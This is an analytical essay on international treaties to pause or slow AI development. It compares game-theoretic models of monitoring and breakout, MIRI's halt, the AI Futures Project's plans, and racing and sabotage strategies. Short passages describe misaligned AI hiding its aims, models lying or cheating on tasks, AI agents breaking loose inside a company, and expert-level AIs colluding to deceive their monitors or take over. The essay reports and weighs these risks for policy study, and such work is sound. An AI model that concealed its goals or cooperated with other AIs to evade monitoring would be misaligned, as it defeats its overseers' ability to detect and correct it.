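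If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country whose breakout goes unanswered gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. If both race, each gets 1.0, and a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each instead of 2.5.

Monitoring can change this, because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own development. The cheating country then gets 1.0, the payoff from a race, instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, which lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5.

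If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of discovering it within a response window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−mw). For a 32% chance, *m* must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the discovery rate needed.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while cooperating raises it by 1.5, from the 1.0 it would get in a race to 2.5. A country will refuse monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

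| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost per country | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's proposed pause would last five years.

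A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but it would not reassure a government that sees one successful breakout as a catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months. Raising that chance to 90% would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

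### What would make the pause last longer?

The date depends heavily on some of Gan's assumptions and very little on others.

| Change to the main case | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
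| A full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still 6 months behind | Never |

In Gan's analysis, the length of takeoff hardly affects how long a pause lasts, while growth in computing power affects it a great deal. Expecting a slow takeoff might therefore be a poor reason to expect a durable pause. But takeoff length has so little effect partly because Gan doubles it while still assuming that the follower is six months behind and initially needs 12 months to catch up. If a slower takeoff also meant that rivals took longer to catch up, the pause would last longer.

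Governments might be able to control the growth in computing power. In Gan's equations, the follower's window shrinks only because its research capacity grows, so freezing its stock of chips would keep the window from shrinking. The draft treaty would also let its governing council limit yearly chip production, to prevent countries from building up the means for a rapid breakout. Gan's figure of 18.9 months applies to a pause that limits development but lets chips accumulate.

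Better verification technology could lengthen a pause by making monitoring cheaper. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause by about 13 months, to month 31.8. The model can't cover a longer period because it assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater would not have time to catch up before development resumed. If the cost rose by about three-quarters, the pause would not start. Gan holds the cost fixed, but it would probably rise if better algorithms forced inspectors to watch many more small sites.

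Matching safety research helps because it makes mutual restraint safer without making a breakout more attractive. Gan estimates that this research would cut the risk of catastrophe remaining after a 36-month pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game is cut by the same proportion, the pause lasts more than six months longer.

### Would near-equal rivals ever agree?

In Gan's model, equal rivals may never reach an agreement because neither has much time to respond to the other. In the main case, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, which fades as the follower catches up. A follower that keeps pace through its own research avoids this slowdown and catches up in six months. That is shorter than the critical window, so the two countries never agree. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in only 4.4 months.

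The United States and China may be close to this boundary. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan uses an estimate of about 12 months from the AI Futures Project. At Gan's monitoring cost, a six-month catch-up time would rule out an agreement, while 12 months would allow one lasting a year and a half. The answer depends largely on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones, which Gan infers from the assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measuring directly.

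If two countries have equal AI and equal computing power, one that breaks out of the pause has no gap to close and takes the lead immediately. How long the agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is enough, the countries never agree. If it takes 12 months, they can keep the pause until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

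If the leader is expected to end up with 55% of control after a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from sharing control and more to gain from cheating, so the pause lasts only until month 10.8. A 55% share for the follower would extend it to month 25.7.

Cheaper monitoring could make an agreement between near-equals possible. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, shorter than the 4.4 months a follower with equal computing power would need.

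### How much would a longer pause achieve?

Gan also simulates how a pause affects the chance of catastrophe, starting from a scenario in which racing is extremely dangerous.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

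An agreement adds little in the first year, because the leader could pause alone for almost as much benefit. It becomes valuable in the second year, when a leader pausing alone would lose its lead. A pause that collapsed after a year would therefore have achieved little more than the leader could have achieved without a treaty.

These low figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes its takeoff, perhaps because it can then protect the world from the other country's AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country also completes its takeoff, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause also rises from 2.3% to 10.3% if takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18.

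Rules that slow only the leader can backfire. A monthly limit on risk would reduce the danger from the leader's own AI, but it would slow the leader most near the end of takeoff, when AI is very capable and the follower could catch up. The global chance of catastrophe would then rise from 80% to 97%. Making the leader use older models for its research would raise the chance to 87%. But the leader could reduce it to 41% by devoting 5% of its computing power to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout takeoff. A domestic rule can therefore still reduce the risk when a rival is racing, but its effect depends heavily on when during takeoff it slows the leader.

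### How reliable is the 18.9-month figure?

The general argument is stronger than the date. If each country's chips accumulate while its AI does not advance, a later breakout will succeed faster. The date also depends on the values assigned to survival and control, and on the cost of monitoring. Gan says no evidence guides the first two and calls the monitoring cost illustrative. The 18-month takeoff, the six-month lead and the risk of racing come from the AI Futures Project's judgements in one scenario.

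The model also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss, which may be wrong. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to attack or threaten the leader.

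The leader might cheat as well. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as the leader's chips accumulate, the last date can move earlier, from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

Other omissions could move the date either way. Gan's monitoring cost covers money and staff, but not the secrets inspectors might learn. False alarms could break up an agreement that both sides were keeping. But governments that expected to renew the pause repeatedly might have more reason to comply. Even when the conditions for cooperation hold, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

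Gan also replaces the game's assumed risks with those of the scenario itself, which raises the chance that racing ends in catastrophe from 40% to 80%. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than race, so the follower would not believe its threat to restart, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. As safety research continues during the pause, racing becomes less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4 the response window is too short. Both countries would therefore keep the pause only between those two points, and something other than the threat to restart would have to sustain it for the first six months.

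Lower risks don't solve the problem, because they make avoiding a race worth less. If a full-speed takeoff by the leader alone carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat to restart is believable from the start. But the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately, in month 0.1, or in month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

These results depend on the assumption that a restart is the only punishment for cheating. The draft treaty would also allow sanctions and, in the worst case, action to disrupt a country's AI development. If such penalties cut the payoff for a country caught cheating in the main game from 1.0 to zero, without lowering the other side's payoff, the critical window would fall from 6.89 months to about 4.4 months. The pause would then still be worth keeping after two years.

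## Why do some who expect superintelligence soon want a treaty?

Many of the people who press hardest for a treaty to halt or slow AI expect superintelligence within years. A short timeline makes it less likely that a treaty will be ready in time, but they still want one because they think nobody can make superintelligence safe without it.

Some who expect superintelligence soon argue that companies could build it within a few years, but that learning to make it safe will take longer than any country's lead over its rivals. If one country stops alone for longer than its lead lasts, it lets someone else build superintelligence first. They conclude that countries can get enough time only by slowing down together.

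MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty described above, said it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away (Bensinger et al., *The Problem*, 2025). In a podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

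The leads are short by comparison. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Scher and colleagues add that if the United States and China both stopped but let other countries continue, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A treaty between the two countries would therefore have to restrain others too.

The case for a treaty depends mostly on the claim about safety. Amodei expects powerful AI just as soon but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks companies can build it safely. Kokotajlo thinks the safety work will probably take more than a year. A misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, might understand its situation and hide those aims until it no longer needed to, so developers couldn't fix the problem by trial and error. He also expects developers to have to stop several times on the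 way to superintelligence and redo some training, and these delays would add up. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research.

Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers had not solved by 2025. Users could still trick the best models into giving forbidden answers, and the models sometimes lied or cheated on their tasks. These failures are fair evidence that developers don't fully control what they build, but they don't show how long the remaining work will take.

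The six people who wrote the AI Futures Project's plan disagree about how likely misaligned AI is to take over, but all six recommend a treaty. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports their estimates for a case in which the leading company slows down for a few months and then resumes. Two of them put the chance of a takeover at roughly 70%, while a third put it at about 20%. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to justify a treaty, since the nuclear industry guards against far less likely accidents that would kill far fewer people.

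### MIRI's halt with no end date

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council. The council could admit other powerful states but would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. The two countries would attract others with promises of security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanction those that refused to join.

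Anyone could do a training run of up to 10²² calculations without permission. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would monitor them. Larger runs would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the calculations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. But if algorithms kept improving at the pace given earlier, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months.

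This is why the treaty would also restrict research. It would ban work on more capable general models and work that could undermine inspections, and it might later ban research on ways of building AI that need few chips. Approved training runs could use only methods on an official list. Finding an unfamiliar method would give inspectors evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues want to stop before the danger is clear because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, limits on training aren't enough, since anyone with a copy can run it. Governments would then have to supervise how people use AI, which is much more intrusive than limiting training. Waiting also lets chips spread to more owners and places, making them harder to track, and gives governments time to build secret data centres. In 2025 Scher and colleagues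 thought large secret data centres probably didn't exist yet.

Governments might also learn of a dangerous model late. AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, but the public learned how serious this was only in August, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name.

MIRI's draft aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, but it may already be partly too late for that. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that such automation was starting across the industry. If he is right, a treaty negotiated now would probably need the controls on AI use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

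The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a single, globally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer a treaty that allows a long halt because leaders could end it early.

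They acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it, so they propose introducing it in stages. Miotti, who calls for an immediate prohibition, is asking governments to make the same decision in principle.

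### Plan A's slowdown with a timetable

The AI Futures Project published its proposal in July 2026 as a story called *AI 2040*. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 if nobody intervened, but governments make a deal that delays it by a decade. The project recommends this deal but doesn't expect it to happen, and forecasts only what would follow if it did.

| Year | What happens in Plan A |
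|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. They declare their chips, admit inspectors and stop new training |
| 2030 | Training and research resume under shared rules |
| 2035 | AI equals the best human experts in every field, and the parties stop making it more capable |
| 2040 | The parties begin a careful advance to superintelligence |

The deal starts with a crude check in which owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare their big purchases and sales, and analysts in many countries compare the lists. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its compute. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and might then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

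In the scenario, from 2030 the parties slow down whenever they need to for safety, and companies publish nearly all their research, though customers' conversations stay private. Rivals can see how each model is trained, which lets them raise the alarm about a dangerous one and lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. This counts as slow in the scenario, but the American economy still grows by about 50% in 2032 alone.

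The parties also try to keep the progress reversible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal broke down after several years, the countries might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they had when they signed. Larsen (2026) reports in *Plan A* that researcher Tom Davidson calls this stored compute "dry tinder". The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make takeoff six times slower. If the same relation held in reverse, tenfold growth would shorten a one-year takeoff to two months.

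To prepare for the deal's possible collapse, Plan A would have each side build its new data centres within the other's reach, with China building in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal did collapse, each side would move to seize the other's machines, and the owner would destroy them first. No government has agreed to anything like this, and both would have to risk some of their most valuable property. Larsen is interested in a version of the plan that relies mainly on limiting compute, which would leave less compute available if the deal collapsed and, he thinks, be easier to enforce.

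### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* also describes other ways the United States could respond in 2029. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compares them in a supplement, and Hamamoto reports the figures from it.

| Plan | What the United States does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with other countries | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
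| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Joins a global halt of at least a few years | – | – | – | No separate figure |

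Takeoff here means the period from an Automated Coder to AI that could take over the world. The lengths and outcomes are Lifland's median estimates, assuming the government attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors, all of whom rate Plan D as the most likely. Rodriguez and Cox give a somewhat higher 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", which is a broader description.

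Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. His colleagues rank the plans in the same order but differ on the size of the gap. All of them put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A between 70% and 81%. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts it at 10% and Ryan Greenblatt at 55%. By these estimates, the treaty raises the chance of avoiding takeover, compared with Plan D, by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo but at most 26 for Greenblatt.

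In the story, Plan C fails because China insists on checking American compliance itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company pauses reluctantly, then resumes after its competitors catch up. Plan B begins with cyberattacks and moves on to physical sabotage. By 2031, the president has to choose between handing control to AI and escalating towards war.

The 2029 start may be too late by the authors' own forecasts. Their November forecast suggests that Top-Expert-Dominating AI could well arrive before 2028. If it did, negotiations would begin when the parties already had the level of AI at which Plan A pauses in 2035. The authors say they want something like Plan A soon, and that the story needed some date.

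They have also become more willing to start with domestic rules. According to Hamamoto, the group suggested in August that such rules could later grow into an international agreement. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. One possible rule would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Another would reserve set shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In Gan's simulation, only the second kind of rule reduced the risk when a rival kept racing.

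In September Kokotajlo asked the Senate for something similar. He cited estimates that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research, and suggested lowering that share to about 10%. By the group's rule of thumb, this fivefold cut would make takeoff about three and a half times slower.

### How long to stop, and at what level

The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S, which resembles MIRI's halt, might be better than Plan A. But it recommends Plan A, mainly because it expects even a well-run halt to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Safety researchers would have had only weaker AI to study during the halt, so the new race would begin with less safety progress.

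The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why a treaty would provide only limited time. Arms control treaties end. The limits that Russia and the United States kept on their nuclear weapons for decades were suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, but it would eventually do so. Cheaper training would in time allow a university laboratory to build dangerous AI. The longer people wait for AI that could help prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, the more likely they are to suffer one first.

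The group's modelling gives about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement dissolves or badly weakens by then. The second figure is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6% a year over 11 years. At that rate, an agreement would have about a 21% chance of lasting 25 years. A halt lasting decades would need a much sturdier agreement than the group expects.

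MIRI's ban on research might let inspectors keep up with AI progress for much longer. In the *AI 2040* version of Plan S, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model would then take a decade, instead of a year, to fall by a factor of three. Scher and colleagues still concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

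The proposals would also halt AI progress at different levels of ability. MIRI would stop it well below the level of the best human experts, while Plan A would let AI reach that level so that it could help with alignment research. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve alignment in a few years. Until people could trust them, the AIs would work in sealed data centres, monitored by other companies' AIs. If they failed to solve alignment, the pause could continue past 2040, though Alexander's reasons for hurrying would still apply.

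Scher and colleagues call relying on AIs to do alignment research an irresponsible gamble. The first human-level AIs may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need good reason to believe either that these AIs were honest or that they could get useful work out of dishonest ones.

Readers of *AI 2040* have also objected that people would lose control of millions of expert-level AIs long before 2040, however strict the rules. The authors reply that all legal research would be public, and that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. That is a good answer about human cheats, but a weaker one about AIs that cooperate to deceive their monitors. For that threat, the case for stopping at expert level depends on security that nobody has yet tested against such AIs.

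### Too many unlikely steps?

Plan A needs an American president to propose a deal, China to accept it, inspections to work, the agreement to last and researchers to solve alignment. On the figures above, the chance that the plan both happens and leads to a great future is only about 1–6%.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post argues that a government that accepted the danger would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to negotiate while leaving them in private hands. The plan to share the lead may also fail if China refuses to stay behind and the United States insists on staying ahead. Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. The Shenzhen summit provides little evidence for either view, since neither leader proposed a limit to the other.

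Campaigning for a treaty can be worthwhile even at low odds. On Lifland's numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the chance of an AI takeover by about half a point. That could be worth more than a smaller but more likely success, although the same campaign might instead help bring about Plan B. Political odds can also change quickly. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that governments ordered lockdowns and handed out trillions in 2020, which almost nobody had thought possible that January.

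### Can anyone stop research on algorithms?

A researcher can find a better way to train AI without a factory, and a ban that misses one such discovery could fail suddenly. MIRI's answer is to monitor the few people able to do this research. That answer was more convincing in 2025, because monitoring people helps less as AI becomes able to do more of the research, and the treaty would leave existing models running.

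Plan A mostly avoids the problem by making research public. It would steer companies towards larger training runs instead of cleverer methods, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm. Publication would also help secret projects, but Plan A relies on their lack of chips. It argues that a breakthrough that makes chips unimportant is unlikely, because people have long sought one without success. But AIs doing research at a hundred times human speed might search much more effectively.

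### Would states that break treaties enforce this one?

The draft treaty's inspections are meant to expose secret cheating, but they can't stop a country from cheating openly. To prevent open cheating, Scher and colleagues rely on the threat of sanctions or disruption. That threat is believable against a small country, but less so against the United States or China, each of which would provide half of the enforcement.

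Kokotajlo replies that enemies can cooperate closely without trust. American and Soviet officials planned much of the Second World War together while Soviet agents spied on the atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials in each country in constant contact, adjusting the arrangement as they go. But the wartime allies had an enemy already attacking them both, and their cooperation broke down soon after it surrendered.

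Others fear governments that enforce a treaty would abuse their powers at home, since they could use the information they collect on chips and researchers against their critics. Scher and colleagues think an unregulated race is worse, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

### What if progress stalls anyway?

If AI stops improving well short of superintelligence, a treaty would impose burdens to prevent something that wouldn't have happened anyway. Alexander says that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of this matters. But if the treaty delayed those inventions, the delay would matter to the people waiting for them. Mowshowitz says that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A.

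In that case, people would lose much more under MIRI's treaty than under Plan A. The treaty would forbid even training runs smaller than the ones companies were already carrying out in 2025, so people would miss out on real improvements even if superintelligence was impossible. Under Plan A, training would stop for about a year and then resume as fast as safety allowed. If AI then stalled by itself, the later pauses would hold back little progress, but companies would still have given up their research secrets, and governments would have paid for inspections they didn't need.

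Kokotajlo doubts that a stall is coming. People have often claimed that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, could not cross some barrier, and developers have got past each one within a couple of years. That record is a reason to expect more progress, but it can't rule out a barrier between expert-level AI and superintelligence, because nobody has yet reached that point.

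## Why do others who expect it as soon want a national lead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected superintelligence by 2030, about as soon as many treaty supporters do. But he thought a safety treaty between the United States and China was "fanciful". In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he argued that the United States should win the race and offer its rivals an agreement once victory was certain.

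### From AGI in 2027 to an American project

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner extended the trends of 2024 and concluded that AI could match the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. He expected AI companies to have enough chips by then to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, and to soon run them at ten or more times human speed.

Better algorithms were making AI about three times more efficient each year. Aschenbrenner thought that automated researchers could do ten years of this work in one, making AI 100,000 times more efficient. A gain of roughly that size separated OpenAI's GPT-2, which he compared to a preschool child, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright secondary-school pupil. He thought the same leap from AGI would produce superintelligence, perhaps in less than a year.

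He assumed that a million times as much research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. They would achieve that speed-up by making fewer mistakes and choosing better experiments. He also allowed a year or two for automating the hardest parts of the job. The best counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading companies' progress if extra effort matters so much. One possible answer is that academics lack chips, but automated researchers might run short of them too.

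In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country that had it a year or more before its rivals could then gain an advantage like that of the American-led coalition over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought the advantage from superintelligence would overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. In a very fast takeoff, a lead of a few months might be enough.

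He therefore predicted, in *The Project*, that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think private companies could keep out Chinese spies, and he did not want their chief executives to control the most powerful weapon in the world. A single project could also use part of its lead for safety. If it were two years ahead rather than two months, it could, for example, stop for six months in the middle of takeoff.

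Close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the project. The United States would make an offer to China and other rivals only once it was clear that it would win. They would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules, in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in their affairs. Aschenbrenner models this on the nuclear order, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power if they did not build bombs.

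An agreement like this could take effect sooner than a treaty between equals, because the United States could use superintelligence to enforce it. But China would have little reason to trust the offer. Its leaders would have only America's promise to leave them alone once the American advantage became decisive, and their last chance to attack would come before then.

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up better than his political ones. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared them with the evidence up to May 2026 and found the technology mostly on track, but no merger of the companies and no coalition of democracies. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. They asked the US government to prepare to slow this research through international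 coordination.

He also expected China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understood what was at stake. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) cited a speech by Xi as evidence that China was already mobilising vast resources to catch up with and overtake the United States.

### How much depends on a fast takeoff?

A short lead makes very little difference unless takeoff is fast. The table shows the gap between two countries, measured in years of military progress at the pace before takeoff.

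| Speed of military progress | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10 times the old pace | 20 months | 5 years | 20 years |
| 40 times the old pace | 6 years 8 months | 20 years | 80 years |

At ten times the old pace, a century of technological progress would take a decade, which is slightly slower than Aschenbrenner expected. A country would then need a two-year lead to match the smallest estimate of the technological gap in the Gulf War, 20 years. A six-month lead would be enough only at 40 times the old pace. His claim that a few months could be decisive therefore holds only if takeoff is much faster or there is another route to victory. He suggests one such route, in which the first superintelligences disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone has built new weapons.

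The coalition had also built its weapons before the Gulf War began. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that before a better AI model can produce a better army, people have to obtain minerals, build factories and organise military units. That work could take up much of a short lead, unless AI speeds up construction as much as it speeds up research.

Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties also depends on a fast takeoff. He argues that the superpowers could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few more would gain little. In a fast takeoff, a few months of secret AI research might give a country that cheated a decisive advantage. In a slow takeoff, other countries would have time to respond, and he accepts that ordinary regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly.

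Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also doubt that a country could gain a decisive advantage by pulling ahead gradually. Its rivals would see the result coming and could interfere, and the technology would probably spread to them in the meantime.

A lead would still be useful in a slow takeoff. As *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes, supporters of racing seldom use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei, for example, wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority". A country can have superior forces without being able to impose its will on everyone else, and many governments would pay a lot for them. But the superpowers signed arms control treaties while competing for military superiority, so wanting it is not a good reason to delay an agreement.

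### Would a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that a country racing to build superintelligence would put itself in extreme danger.

A rival that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to attack the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons that it hoped would not provoke nuclear retaliation. Rivals that did not understand what superintelligence could do would not have this reason to attack, but they would not be racing either. The United States would find it very hard to hide its progress, because the project would need enormous data centres. Its rivals might also hold back because they thought they could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Better security could keep spies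 from stealing the research and erasing the lead, but it would also give a rival more reason to attack.

The fast progress that would make a lead decisive would also leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Anyone who controlled it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end American democracy. Aschenbrenner sees this danger in private companies, but he trusts the constitution, the courts and the military chain of command to restrain a government project. Katzke and Futerman doubt that these checks would hold against such a concentration of power, especially if the project was secret and rushed.

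They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Even inspections that are far from perfect could give a country that much confidence.

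In Gan's model, by contrast, each country is tempted to cheat, because racing alone is worth 3.2 and a shared pause is worth only 2.5. The two models differ in how good winning is. Gan assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe when one country races alone. If that chance were above 34% and nothing else changed, racing alone would be worth less than a shared pause, and Gan's game would become a trust dilemma too. The 11% threshold is therefore convincing only to someone who already thinks winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it.

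Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification now looks less justified. In 2024 they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, although they warned that better algorithms might change this. By late 2026 companies were using general-purpose models both to serve customers and to build the next models, so the most dangerous research looked much like ordinary business.

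Other critics question whether governments need to treat AI as a race. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, because supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a fight for national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. That may be true, but it leaves open what a government should do if its rival is already racing.

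### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to stop any country that tries to win the race to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could disrupt the rival's training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every country expects this response, none has much to gain from a sudden dash for superintelligence.

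They reject both a moratorium and an American Manhattan Project. They think a moratorium would fail because armies want the dangerous abilities it is supposed to prevent and each side would suspect the other of cheating, and that a Manhattan Project would be too large to hide and would invite the sabotage they describe.

States can threaten sabotage without negotiating anything, so deterrence could start much sooner than a treaty. But it would work only if takeoff was slow enough for spies to notice a dangerous project and for leaders to act before it succeeded. If the decisive progress took a few weeks in a data centre that also served ordinary customers, a rival might attack too late, or attack a harmless project out of fear. Sabotage could also escalate into war, which is a risk in the AI Futures Project's Plan B.

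*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to make those threats more stable. The original paper proposes that states tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. These measures would require a good deal of cooperation, so deterrence might work best alongside a modest agreement, even though its supporters present it as an alternative to a moratorium.

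### Amodei's middle course

Amodei also fears a Chinese victory, but he wants American companies to slow down before anyone has won. His plan, which he set out in September 2026, has three steps that need not happen in strict order: evaluators inside each leading company, limits on pace agreed among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as democracies can verify compliance. The evaluators would have lasting access, much like an employee's. The second step would need government help because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

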